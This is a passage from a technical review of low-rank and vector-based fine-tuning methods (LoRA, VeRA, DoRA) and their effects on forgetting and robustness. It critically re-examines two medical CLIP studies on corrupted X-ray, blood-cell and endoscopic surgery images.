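DoRA is a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of the weights separately. VeRA's gain of 0.2 points is negligible. Yin and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning needs a minimum trainable capacity, which methods that train only scaling vectors don't reach. Their test of LoRA at different ranks supports this, since rank 1 scored 40.5%, no better than the untuned model, while ranks 8 to 32 scored 42.3% to 43.9%.

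VeRA may also have failed here partly because its vectors changed little from their starting values. Yin and colleagues gave every method rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.00001. Kopiczko and colleagues had used ranks of 256 or 1,024 in most of their main experiments, and learning rates between 0.004 and 0.1, 400 to 10,000 times higher. VeRA's output vector $b$ starts at zero. If the optimiser was of the usual Adam type, which moves each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, 1,024 steps could bring the entries of $b$ to about 0.01 at most. Yin and colleagues tried other learning rates only for LoRA, and all of them were lower.

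Capacity can't be the only factor either, because DoRA beat full fine-tuning, and training only the normalisation layers, which also have very few parameters, reached 41.8%. The study still gives reason not to assume that about a thousand trained parameters per layer will suffice for every task. It is weaker evidence about few-shot image classification, where every example comes with its correct label and the backbone often separates the classes fairly well before tuning.

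## Why tuning on a few clean examples moves accuracy under shift

The clean-corrupted gap $G$ is clean accuracy $A$ minus Mean-C, so Mean-C equals $A - G$. With $\Delta$ for the tuned model's value minus the untuned model's, it follows that

$$\Delta\text{Mean-C} = \Delta A - \Delta G$$

Tuning can therefore raise accuracy under corruption by raising clean accuracy, by narrowing the gap between the two, or both. For example, a model that distinguishes the classes poorly before tuning could improve by learning them, while a model that already distinguishes them well could improve by becoming less sensitive to corruption.

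| | Learns the task | Becomes less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50% → 70% | 70% → 70% |
| Mean-C | 40% → 55% | 40% → 55% |
| Clean-corrupted gap | 10 → 15 points | 30 → 15 points |
| Change in Mean-C | 20 − 5 = +15 | 0 + 15 = +15 |

Both models gain 15 points on Mean-C, but corruption now lowers the first model's accuracy by more than it did before tuning. Mean-C alone does not show this difference.

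Reporting clean accuracy as well distinguishes these two extremes, but real results are usually a mixture of them. The gap also tends to widen as a model learns, because a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Comparing the tuned model with the untuned one therefore can't show how much of a gain comes from the labels and how much from the tuning method. Separating the two requires training with another method on the same labelled examples.

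One such control is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the backbone's unchanged features. If the probe matches the tuned model's 70% clean accuracy and 55% Mean-C, the labels alone account for the gain. If it reaches 70% clean accuracy but only 48% Mean-C, the adapted features contribute the other 7 points of Mean-C. Full fine-tuning on the same labels tests whether keeping the update small helped. These controls matter most in fields like surgery, where an untuned model may barely distinguish the classes.

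### How learning the task can reduce accuracy under shift

Tuning can also raise clean accuracy and lower accuracy under shift. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this with a two-layer linear model, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$. The matrix $B$ stands for the pretrained backbone and turns the input into $k$ features, and the vector $v$ is the new classifier, or head. For one training example with prediction error $e = f(x) - y$ and squared loss, the gradient for the backbone is

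$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = 2e\,v\,x^\top$$

The gradient for the feature weights, multiplied by any direction $u$ perpendicular to every training input $x$, is zero because $x^\top u = 0$. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data, and the head adapts to those changed features. When an input lies along a direction absent from that data, the model applies the new head to old features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

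A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The true rule is $y = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. The pretrained features are perfect, with $B = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, so a head of $v = 5$ reproduces the rule exactly. Every training input lies along the first axis, for example $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 3$.

- A linear probe keeps $B$ and solves $0.6v = 3$. This gives $v = 5$, which is also right for the second axis.
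- Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and moves $v$ together with the first entry of $B$, which we can call $b_1$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −0.36, and training stops when $vb_1 = 3$. The solution is $v \approx 1.68$ and $b_1 \approx 1.78$.

Both models fit the training data perfectly. For the input $(0, 1)$, where the correct answer is 4, the probe predicts 4 and the fine-tuned model predicts $0.8 \times 1.68 = 1.34$. Stopping early wouldn't help, because $v$ climbs from 0 to 1.68 and the prediction is closest to 4 at the end of training. Starting full fine-tuning from the probe's head does help, because the error is already zero at $v = 5$ and the weights don't change.

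Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the squared error $L_{\text{ood}}$ under shift, which holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The cosine measures how strongly the pretrained features respond to directions missing from the training data. The term $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the best one, $w_\star$ is the true rule, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The bound is informative only if the features are good (small $\epsilon$) and the starting head is bad ($\varphi$ not small). When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning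 does better than a probe on data like the training set, because it can correct the features there.

The experiments covered ten natural shifts, including sketches, satellite images from other continents and the four ImageNet variants. On average, full fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than a linear probe in-distribution (ID), at 85.1% against 82.9%, but 6.9 points lower out-of-distribution (OOD), at 59.3% against 66.2%. Probing first and then fine-tuning beat both, at 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD. Fine-tuning alone trailed the probe most, by about 24 points, on DomainNet, where models tuned on sketches had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings. It trailed by about 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. It beat the probe only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose collectors had tried to reproduce the original data. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to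 choose when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% OOD, against 67.1% for the probe.

Their direct measurement of distortion gives the theory weaker support. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features moved more, as the theory requires, but the difference is much smaller than in the linear model, where features in directions absent from the training data don't move at all. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning cut both distances to about 0.001.

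None of the ten shifts was a corruption like blur or noise, and the training sets ranged from 20,000 examples to over a million. A handful of images per class may not cover even the task's ordinary variation. Earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues found that a linear probe can then outperform full fine-tuning on in-distribution data too, but that full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets tested once there were more than about 30 examples per class. At 16 shots, the linear probe is therefore a harder control to beat than full fine-tuning. A CLIP-style model has some protection because its text vectors serve as a ready-made head. Where zero-shot accuracy is already high, that head starts close to a good one and should need little correction.

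Freezing the backbone and adding LoRA doesn't remove the problem. Each training step adds combinations of training inputs to the rows of LoRA's matrix $A$, so for a direction $u$ orthogonal to those inputs, the product $Au$ keeps its random starting value $A_0u$. But $B$ (here LoRA's second matrix) has moved away from zero, so the layer's output for $u$ changes by $BA_0u$, a change never tested on any training example. Full fine-tuning of a single layer would leave its response to $u$ unchanged. VeRA's random matrices have a similar effect to LoRA's. Kim, Jeong and colleagues warn in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* that naive parameter-efficient tuning can bias CLIP strongly towards in-distribution data.

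### Does a small update do less harm?

An update with few parameters may still do a lot of damage. Most tests of this use language models and measure forgetting, so they give only indirect evidence about blurred or smoky images. They are still relevant, because forgetting could include losing the pretrained model's tolerance of varied inputs.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics and then tested it on common sense and school science. After tuning on programming questions and answers, the model scored 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. After tuning on mathematics, the scores were almost the same, at 0.559 with full fine-tuning and 0.567 with LoRA at rank 256.

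LoRA also often learned less than full fine-tuning. At rank 64 it solved 41.7% of programming problems after four passes through the training data, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. Biderman and colleagues call it "trivial" that a model that changes less will forget less, and they also compared how much the methods forgot when they had learned the same amount. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on programming and forgot less, but full fine-tuning had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting on mathematics.

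Later studies differ on how much of the advantage is real. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the most favourable result for LoRA. When the language model BERT learned several tasks in turn, it forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned considerably less to begin with.

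Two other comparisons found no clear advantage:

- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) matched the amount learned on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a general-knowledge test, both methods gained 168 correct answers, while full fine-tuning lost 188 and LoRA lost 176. On medical questions LoRA lost more, 286 against 264.
- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found comparable forgetting when models learned to translate, perhaps because translation lies closer than programming to what they could already do.

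*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) offers an explanation based on learning rates. It reproduces the pattern that Biderman and colleagues found when each method uses the learning rate at which it learns most, but full fine-tuning at a lower rate can learn more and forget less than LoRA. This is a good reason to compare the methods' whole trade-off curves between learning and forgetting instead of single tuned models.

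### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of forgetting inside the weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each term picks up one input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and sends it out in direction $u_i$. An intruder dimension is a singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix that resembles none of the pretrained singular vectors $x_i$:

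$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders with large singular values in LoRA-tuned models, and almost none in the ten strongest directions of fully tuned models. VeRA tuning also produced intruders. When LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equal accuracy on the new task with RoBERTa-base, LoRA usually forgot less, which counts against the view that it forgets less only because it learns less. At high learning rates, though, LoRA produced many more intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning, while its accuracy on the new task stayed about the same.

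In one RoBERTa model, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 70% of its size after training removed 33.2% of the forgetting and left accuracy on the new task unchanged. Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction instead made forgetting worse, so the benefit depended on which direction was shrunk. In a rank-16 Llama-2 model tuned on mathematics, halving the intruders removed 40.4% of the forgetting but lowered test accuracy by 6.6%.

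Wang and colleagues object to the cosine test because reordering a network's hidden units changes the singular vectors of its weight matrices without changing what the network computes, so a low cosine needn't mean anything is lost. This is mathematically correct, but tuning starts from the pretrained weights and is unlikely to reorder the units, and the shrinking experiment measured forgetting directly.

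It is less clear how many intruders a few-shot update creates. With rank-8 LoRA, Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer when they trained on smaller portions of a dataset, which is encouraging, but at rank 1 the number hardly depended on the amount of data. Wang and colleagues expect small datasets to increase forgetting, because the model specialises in the few examples it has. The experiments on dataset size counted intruders in a language model, so they don't establish how many would appear after tuning on 16 images per class.

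Repeated tuning is a clearer danger. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. Intruders accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, most of all at the lowest ranks. The BERT result above was the opposite, perhaps because the procedures differed. Keeping a separate, unmerged update for each task avoids the accumulation.

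### Parameter count, rank and the size of the change

The word "small" can refer to three different properties of an update $\Delta W$. The parameter count is how many numbers the optimiser may adjust. The rank is how many independent output directions the update can use. The norm measures how large the change is. The spectral norm $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm $\|\Delta W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Only the norm limits how far a layer's output can move:

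$$\|\Delta W x\| \ \le\ \|\Delta W\|_2\,\|x\| \ \le\ \|\Delta W\|_F\,\|x\|$$

Three changes to a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns show how little the properties have to do with each other.

| Change | Entries changed | Rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to one entry | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Add 0.005 to every entry | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Add 0.01 to each diagonal entry | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

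The change to a single entry can move the output 500 times as far as the full-rank change on the diagonal. In VeRA, multiplying the trained vector $b$ by 100 multiplies the change in the output by 100 without adding parameters or rank. Small adapters also tend to be trained with large steps. Biderman and colleagues recommend a learning rate for LoRA about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

Few-shot adapters for CLIP show the same separation. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, multiplies the adapter's output by a "residual ratio" before adding it to the image features. Lowering the ratio shrinks the change and leaves the parameter count alone. He also joins several separately trained adapters into one. The combined adapter has as many parameters as all of them together, but its output is only their average. (Interpolating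 between old and new weights likewise reduces the size of a change after training.)

Experiments on how rank affects forgetting have produced conflicting results. Biderman and colleagues found more forgetting at higher ranks. *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) found less forgetting at higher ranks in vision transformers that learned tasks in sequence, although LoRETTA, a highly compressed method, also caused little forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found nearly the same forgetting from rank 1 to rank 32 when the tasks relied on almost perpendicular directions.

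A possible reason is that the nominal rank only limits how many directions an update can use. The effective rank estimates how many it does use, and in the last of these studies it stayed near 1 whatever the nominal rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw something similar when they fixed LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ at 8 instead of raising it with the rank. A rank-768 update then had an effective rank below 50, and high-rank models forgot more at the same task accuracy.

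The norm of the weight change limits the harm, but the harm also depends on the direction of the change. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) approximates forgetting by $\Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in all the weights and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss on an earlier task, so two updates with the same norm can cause very different amounts of forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) gives an example from six methods compared at equal capacity and learning rates. PiSSA, which starts LoRA's matrices from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights, caused the most forgetting in all 29 mathematics comparisons and all 10 coding comparisons. When each method used its own best learning rate, LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, but it caused the most in one of the others because its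 learning rate was unusually high.

That ranking may not hold everywhere. In one test in *Least but not Last* (2026), PiSSA had a forgetting score of 4.6 and LoRA 6.6. Training weaker singular directions, from the 512th onwards, reduced the score to 2.1 and slightly raised accuracy.

Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a random direction to a matrix should create an intruder once the addition is stronger than the matrix's largest singular value. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, also found a threshold in a simplified mathematical model of attention, where forgetting begins abruptly as the norm of the update grows. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts such a threshold for each layer of real models, and its predictions were within a factor of two for 82.2% of layers. With the norm held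 equal, layers above their threshold had up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the update layer by layer cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model without reducing performance on the task. A penalty on LoRA's weights also limits the size of the update, and in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) it preserved about 4 points of accuracy on the model's original abilities without removing any parameters.

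For a CLIP-style classifier, a bound on how far the output moves also limits which predictions can change. Suppose tuning changes only the image encoder, and the photograph has similarities of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat". If the normalised image vector moves by a distance $\delta$, the lead of "dog" over "cat" can shrink by at most $2\delta$, so the label can't change if $\delta$ is below 0.01. When the tuned layer is the last one, as in RobustEndoCLIP, the norm of the update limits $\delta$ almost directly. The effect of changing an earlier layer can grow through the network, which makes the guarantee much looser. The same limit applies to blurred images that the untuned model gets wrong, so an update small enough to protect every correct answer with a lead of 0.02 can't correct any error where the wrong label leads by more than that.

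## LoRA and VeRA on corrupted medical images and surgical video

Two medical studies directly tested whether a small update, trained only on clean images, raises accuracy on corrupted ones. Imam and colleagues used LoRA in 2025 to build RobustMedCLIP, which classifies still images such as chest X-rays and photographs of blood cells. Rashid and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, used VeRA in 2026 to build RobustEndoCLIP, which classifies endoscopic video. Both models scored higher than their untuned versions on most corrupted test sets. On most datasets, though, the gain came mainly from learning the task, and on a few the tuned model did about as well as one that gives every image the same answer.

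### How the two studies worked

RobustEndoCLIP starts from SurgVLP, the model trained on narrated surgical lectures. Rashid and colleagues froze its encoders and applied VeRA only to the last projection layer of the image encoder, where it trains 1,024 parameters. They trained with Adam for 50 epochs, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 16.

VeRA changes only the last layer, so the backbone produces the same features for a smoky frame before and after tuning. Tuning changes only how the model combines those features before comparing the result with the class prompts. Any accuracy VeRA recovers under smoke must come from information the frozen features still contained.

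The study used three datasets and trained on 16% of each one's training set.

| Dataset | What the model names | Training set | 16% of it | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CholecT50 | Phase of a keyhole gallbladder removal | 35 videos, about 70,000 frames | About 11,200 frames | 5 videos, about 10,000 frames |
| Kvasir | Landmark or disease in the digestive tract | 8,000 images | 1,280 images | 1,200 images |
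| TEMSET-24K | Surgical action in a colorectal operation | 19,400 clips of 30 frames | 3,104 clips | 4,851 clips |

The figure for CholecT50 assumes that Rashid and colleagues sampled frames, which they don't specify. If they sampled whole videos, they would have used five or six.

Their benchmark, Endo-C6, applies six corruptions to the test clips: defocus, fog, shot noise (the grain that appears in low light), motion blur, packet loss in video transmission, and smoke from cautery. They chose these to cover both procedures in the digestive tract, where fog is more typical, and keyhole surgery, where smoke is. Defocus, noise and fog change slowly, while motion blur, packet loss and smoke come in bursts. Every corruption is at severity 5, the strongest level, and none appears in training. Kvasir consists of single images, so it can't test the effects of timing.

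RobustMedCLIP changes more of its model. It starts from BioMedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on 15 million image-text pairs from biomedical articles. Imam and colleagues added rank-16 LoRA to the query, key and value matrices in the image encoder's attention layers. This adds about 890,000 trainable parameters, 1.02% of the total. They trained for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, on 1%, 3%, 7% or 10% of the clean training data. The main results use 10%.

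Imam and colleagues also built a benchmark, MediMeta-C, from five medical image datasets. They report seven corruptions but list eight: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The results tables have no column for JPEG, so seven were tested. With five severities and five datasets, this makes 175 corrupted test sets. They ran the same tests on MedMNIST-C, an earlier benchmark with lower-resolution images of the same five types, for ten dataset cases in total.

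### Clean accuracy rose faster than corrupted accuracy

RobustEndoCLIP improved on both clean accuracy and Mean-C on all three of its datasets. The table gives SurgVLP's result first and RobustEndoCLIP's second.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Mean-C | Clean-corrupted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CholecT50 | 40.21% → 47.06% | 12.57% → 38.29% | 27.6 → 8.8 points |
| Kvasir | 13.75% → 36.50% | 12.38% → 22.20% | 1.4 → 14.3 points |
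| TEMSET-24K | 2.82% → 26.67% | 3.86% → 26.89% | −1.0 → −0.2 points |

Averaged over the datasets, Mean-C tripled from 9.60% to 29.13%. But the change in Mean-C is the change in clean accuracy minus the change in the gap, and that split is very different on each dataset:

- CholecT50: 6.85 + 18.87 = 25.72 points. Most of the gain came from a narrower gap.
- Kvasir: 22.75 − 12.93 = 9.82 points. The model learned to recognise the images, and corruption then destroyed more than half of what it had learned.
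- TEMSET-24K: 23.85 − 0.82 = 23.03 points. Clean and corrupted accuracy rose together.

Only the CholecT50 results show a model becoming less sensitive to corruption. Rashid and colleagues write that tuning also reduced the gap on TEMSET-24K, but SurgVLP had no gap there to reduce. It was slightly more accurate on corrupted clips than on clean ones, as one would expect of a model that is close to guessing.

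RobustMedCLIP's results look more like Kvasir's. In the next table, the first figure is for BioMedCLIP and the second for RobustMedCLIP. Mean-C is averaged over all five severities. mCE uses OpenAI's CLIP as the reference, so an mCE of 100 means as many errors as CLIP.

| Dataset (classes) | Clean accuracy | Mean-C | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediMeta: blood cells (8) | 8.6% → 80.1% | 8.3% → 42.7% | 112.4 → 70.1 |
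| MediMeta: mammograms (2) | 46.9% → 60.7% | 48.6% → 60.6% | 88.9 → 68.2 |
| MediMeta: chest X-rays (3) | 37.5% → 60.9% | 38.0% → 50.8% | 98.4 → 78.0 |
| MediMeta: fundus photographs (2) | 20.9% → 79.4% | 21.0% → 71.6% | 372.3 → 134.1 |
| MediMeta: retinal OCT scans (4) | 20.7% → 67.7% | 22.1% → 48.2% | 103.7 → 69.0 |
| BloodMNIST (8) | 22.7% → 70.1% | 21.2% → 55.6% | 90.0 → 50.7 |
| BreastMNIST (2) | 73.1% → 74.4% | 71.7% → 65.7% | 67.6 → 78.7 |
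| PneumoniaMNIST (2) | 52.6% → 87.0% | 41.2% → 68.0% | 114.7 → 61.0 |
| RetinaMNIST (5) | 18.0% → 12.8% | 21.5% → 14.1% | 122.3 → 133.7 |
| OCTMNIST (4) | 25.5% → 46.5% | 27.4% → 50.5% | 98.4 → 67.1 |

(Fundus photographs show the back of the eye, and OCT scans show the layers of the retina in cross-section.)

The mCE fell in eight of the ten cases, a strong result by that measure alone, and rose on BreastMNIST and RetinaMNIST. Most of the improvement came from higher clean accuracy. Clean accuracy improved more than Mean-C in eight cases, including BreastMNIST, where clean accuracy rose slightly and Mean-C fell. On MediMeta's blood cell dataset, tuning raised clean accuracy by 71 points and Mean-C by 34. As a result, corruption lowered the tuned model's accuracy by 37.3 points on that dataset, compared with 0.3 points for the untuned model.

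Because mCE counts only errors on corrupted images, it can't show a widening gap between clean and corrupted performance. Imam and colleagues also publish clean error on the same scale, where CLIP again scores 100. For the blood cells, clean error fell from 111.2 to 24.3, far more than mCE, which fell from 112.4 to 70.1. The model may have learned the task from its labels, and part of what it learned carried over to corrupted images. That simpler explanation fits the figures better than Imam and colleagues' conclusion that their tuning appears to counteract the effects of corruption directly.

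OCTMNIST is the only dataset where Mean-C rose more than clean accuracy, by 23.1 points against 21.0, but its scores look odd. The tuned model correctly classified 46.5% of clean scans, 64.9% of scans with motion blur and 65.9% of scans with altered brightness. Blur is unlikely to make retinal disease that much easier to recognise. The clean and corrupted images may differ in some other way, perhaps in how they were prepared, so these results are weak evidence of robustness.

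### Learning the task or repeating one answer

Several of the untuned models in these studies performed so poorly that tuning could hardly make them worse. A model that starts this weak can gain a lot of accuracy just by learning which answer is most common.

The clearest example is the fundus photographs, on which BioMedCLIP scored 20.94% both on clean images and under five of the seven corruptions. It was probably giving nearly every image the same label, because predictions that varied with the image would be unlikely to produce the same score six times. There are only two labels, so always giving the other one would score 79.06%. RobustMedCLIP scored 79.38% on clean images, only two more correct answers out of 640 than that. Under corruption it averaged 71.6%, which is worse than always giving the more common label. The fall in mCE from 372.3 to 134.1 is the largest in the study, but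 it could have come almost entirely from switching from the rare label to the common one.

The mammograms follow the same pattern. UniMedCLIP, another untuned medical model, scored 39.57% on the clean images and under every corruption. Giving the opposite answer each time would score 60.43%. RobustMedCLIP scored 60.74% on the clean images, which is one more correct answer out of 326, and between 59.8% and 61.5% under each of the seven corruptions. Its gap of 0.1 points between clean and corrupted accuracy doesn't by itself show robustness, because a model that ignores the image would also have no gap.

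This also affects the two failures, BreastMNIST and RetinaMNIST. BioMedCLIP scored 73.08% on clean BreastMNIST images, the same as always giving the more common label. RobustMedCLIP got two more of the 156 images right but dropped to 65.7% under corruption, perhaps because its predictions had begun to depend on the image, so corrupting the image caused more errors. Neither model was useful on RetinaMNIST, which has five classes. BioMedCLIP scored 18.0% on clean images and RobustMedCLIP 12.8%, while the general-purpose CLIP scored 31.0% without any medical training.

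There is much better evidence of real learning on other datasets. RobustMedCLIP reached 80.1% and 70.1% on the two blood-cell datasets, each with eight classes. On PneumoniaMNIST it reached 87.0%, where always giving the more common label would score about 62.5%. But its PneumoniaMNIST accuracy fell to 40.8% under Gaussian noise and to 37.8% under impulse noise, which is almost exactly what a model would score by always giving the rarer label.

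The same check is harder for RobustEndoCLIP because Rashid and colleagues report neither the number of classes nor how common each one is. SurgVLP's 13.75% on Kvasir is about what guessing would yield with seven equally common classes, and its 2.82% on TEMSET-24K is about what it would yield with 35. If the actual class counts are close to these, SurgVLP did little better than guessing on either task, which explains the small gaps between its clean and corrupted scores.

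After tuning, RobustEndoCLIP was more accurate under five of the six corruptions on TEMSET-24K than on clean clips. For example, it scored 29.92% under smoke and 26.67% on clean clips. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 3-point difference with 4,851 test clips, and smoke doesn't improve visibility. Strong corruption may push the model towards predicting a common action. If about 30% of the test clips show that action, accuracy would be close to 30%.

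Something similar could have happened on CholecT50. Some phases of an operation last longer than others, and a model trained on thousands of labelled frames can learn which is longest. Predicting that phase when smoke hides the scene would give a respectable score. SurgVLP had no labels to learn this from, so it may have defaulted to a short phase and scored 7%. The narrower gap on CholecT50 would then come partly from guessing the most common phase. Per-class accuracy, or the score from always predicting that phase, would show how much.

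### Which corruptions improved

RobustEndoCLIP's accuracy rose by between half a point and nearly 35 points in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset and corruption. SurgVLP's figure again comes first.

| Corruption | CholecT50 | Kvasir | TEMSET-24K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 16.15% → 42.09% | 9.50% → 18.83% | 4.24% → 28.67% |
| Fog | 21.86% → 42.92% | 12.25% → 26.17% | 2.23% → 28.59% |
| Shot noise | 11.39% → 42.66% | 12.80% → 26.08% | 5.17% → 27.14% |
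| Motion blur | 7.38% → 16.83% | 14.75% → 13.50% | 5.10% → 19.98% |
| Packet loss | 11.58% → 46.30% | 14.08% → 37.17% | 4.35% → 27.05% |
| Smoke | 7.08% → 38.91% | 10.91% → 11.42% | 2.07% → 29.92% |

The most interesting result is for packet loss on CholecT50, which lowered SurgVLP's accuracy by 28.6 points and RobustEndoCLIP's by only 0.8, although both models compute identical features up to the last layer. The tuned model stayed so close to its clean accuracy that defaulting to one common phase seems a less likely explanation here than for smoke. More probably, the features still separated the phases, but SurgVLP's original projection mapped the damaged frames to the wrong part of the shared space. Rashid and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that a little supervision can "anchor" the embeddings.

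Tuning helped much less with motion blur. On CholecT50, blur still lowered the tuned model's score by 30 points and replaced smoke as the worst corruption, so Worst-C rose only from 7.08% to 16.83%. If the blurred features have lost the detail that separates one phase from another, no change to the last layer can recover it. Tuning earlier layers might, but the study doesn't test this.

On Kvasir, tuning raised accuracy on clean images by 22.75 points but did not help under motion blur or smoke. Accuracy under motion blur fell from 14.75% to 13.50%, which is 15 fewer correct answers out of 1,200 images. That drop is small enough to be noise, but HecVLP, an untuned model, scored slightly higher than the tuned RobustEndoCLIP under both motion blur (13.75%) and smoke (12.16%).

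The discussion of these results mistakenly gives smoke as the corruption that limits RobustEndoCLIP on CholecT50 and motion blur as the one that limits it on Kvasir. The results table shows the reverse. On CholecT50, which contains gallbladder surgery videos, the model scored 38.91% under smoke and 16.83% under motion blur, so a hospital relying on the text would worry about cautery smoke and overlook camera movement.

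Rashid and colleagues also compared corrupting half of a clip's frames with corrupting all of them. Corrupting every frame consistently lowered Mean-C, most of all for motion blur, packet loss and smoke. These corruptions come and go in a real operation, so scores with every frame corrupted may understate accuracy on a clip that is only briefly corrupted. The comparison doesn't obviously apply to Kvasir, where a clip is one image.

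The effect of corruption on RobustMedCLIP also varied widely by type. The model scored 80.1% on clean blood-cell images, 67.6% when the brightness changed and 64.1% under zoom blur, but only 24.1% under pixelation and 19.1% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Imam and colleagues report that its advantage was clearest on clean and mildly corrupted images and that it remained competitive at higher severities. Endo-C6 uses only the highest severity, so it can't show whether severity affects RobustEndoCLIP in the same way.

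### How many labels the models used

Neither study's main result is few-shot in the strict sense of at most 16 examples per class. For CholecT50, the number of videos may be a better measure of the label budget than the number of frames. Neighbouring frames from the same operation look almost alike, so 11,200 frames from 35 patients contain much less variety than 11,200 separate images.

A fixed percentage also gives very different sample sizes on different datasets. In RobustMedCLIP, 10% of the training data is 55 images for BreastMNIST, 108 for RetinaMNIST and 9,748 for OCTMNIST. BreastMNIST and RetinaMNIST have the smallest samples of the ten, and mCE got worse only on those two. This may be a coincidence, given how the models behaved on both, but it is a reason not to assume that the average result would hold with very few labels. If Imam and colleagues trained one model on all ten samples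 together, retinal OCT scans would have made up about 83% of its training images.

The test of different label budgets comes closer to true few-shot learning. In MediMeta's blood cell dataset, 1% of the training set is about 120 images, or 15 per class.

| Share of training set | Images per class (average) | Clean accuracy | Mean-C | Clean-corrupted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (BioMedCLIP) | 0 | 8.60% | 8.28% | 0.3 points |
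| 1% | 15 | 46.36% | 31.23% | 15.1 points |
| 3% | 45 | 66.45% | 32.23% | 34.2 points |
| 7% | 105 | 73.30% | 44.83% | 28.5 points |
| 10% | 150 | 80.05% | 42.73% | 37.3 points |

The first 15 images per class raised Mean-C by 23 points, two-thirds of the gain from 150 images. This is the best evidence in either study that strict few-shot tuning helps under corruption, though it comes from a single dataset.

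Additional clean labels then improved accuracy far more on clean images than on corrupted ones. Going from 1% to 3% raised clean accuracy by 20 points and Mean-C by 1 point. Going from 7% to 10% raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points and lowered Mean-C by 2.1 points, although a drop that small could reverse in another training run. Rashid and colleagues describe the same tendency on Kvasir, where clean accuracy kept rising with more labels after Mean-C had levelled off. On CholecT50, however, Mean-C and Worst-C both rose steadily. An engineer who chooses the label budget by clean accuracy alone may therefore pay for labels that don't improve robustness.

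Imam and colleagues propose that the variety of image types in the training data matters more than the number of images, and they present their results as support. But their experiments varied only the number of images. A test of the theory would compare, say, 1,000 images of one type with 200 images of each of five types.

Their conclusion that vision transformers are more robust has a similar weakness. A ResNet-50 version of RobustMedCLIP, tuned on 10% of the data, reached only 16.67% accuracy on clean blood-cell images and 15.93% on corrupted ones, where guessing among eight equally common classes would give 12.5%. But it started from MedCLIP's weights and the transformer from BioMedCLIP's, so the pretraining may be responsible. RobustEndoCLIP also has a ResNet-50 backbone, and it learned a good deal from a much smaller update.

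### VeRA against LoRA

Only Rashid and colleagues compared LoRA and VeRA directly, tuning the same final layer with each on 16% of the labels. VeRA had the higher Mean-C on all three datasets. LoRA also raised clean accuracy, notably on CholecT50, but less of its improvement carried over to corrupted clips. This fits their argument that training fewer parameters makes overfitting less likely.

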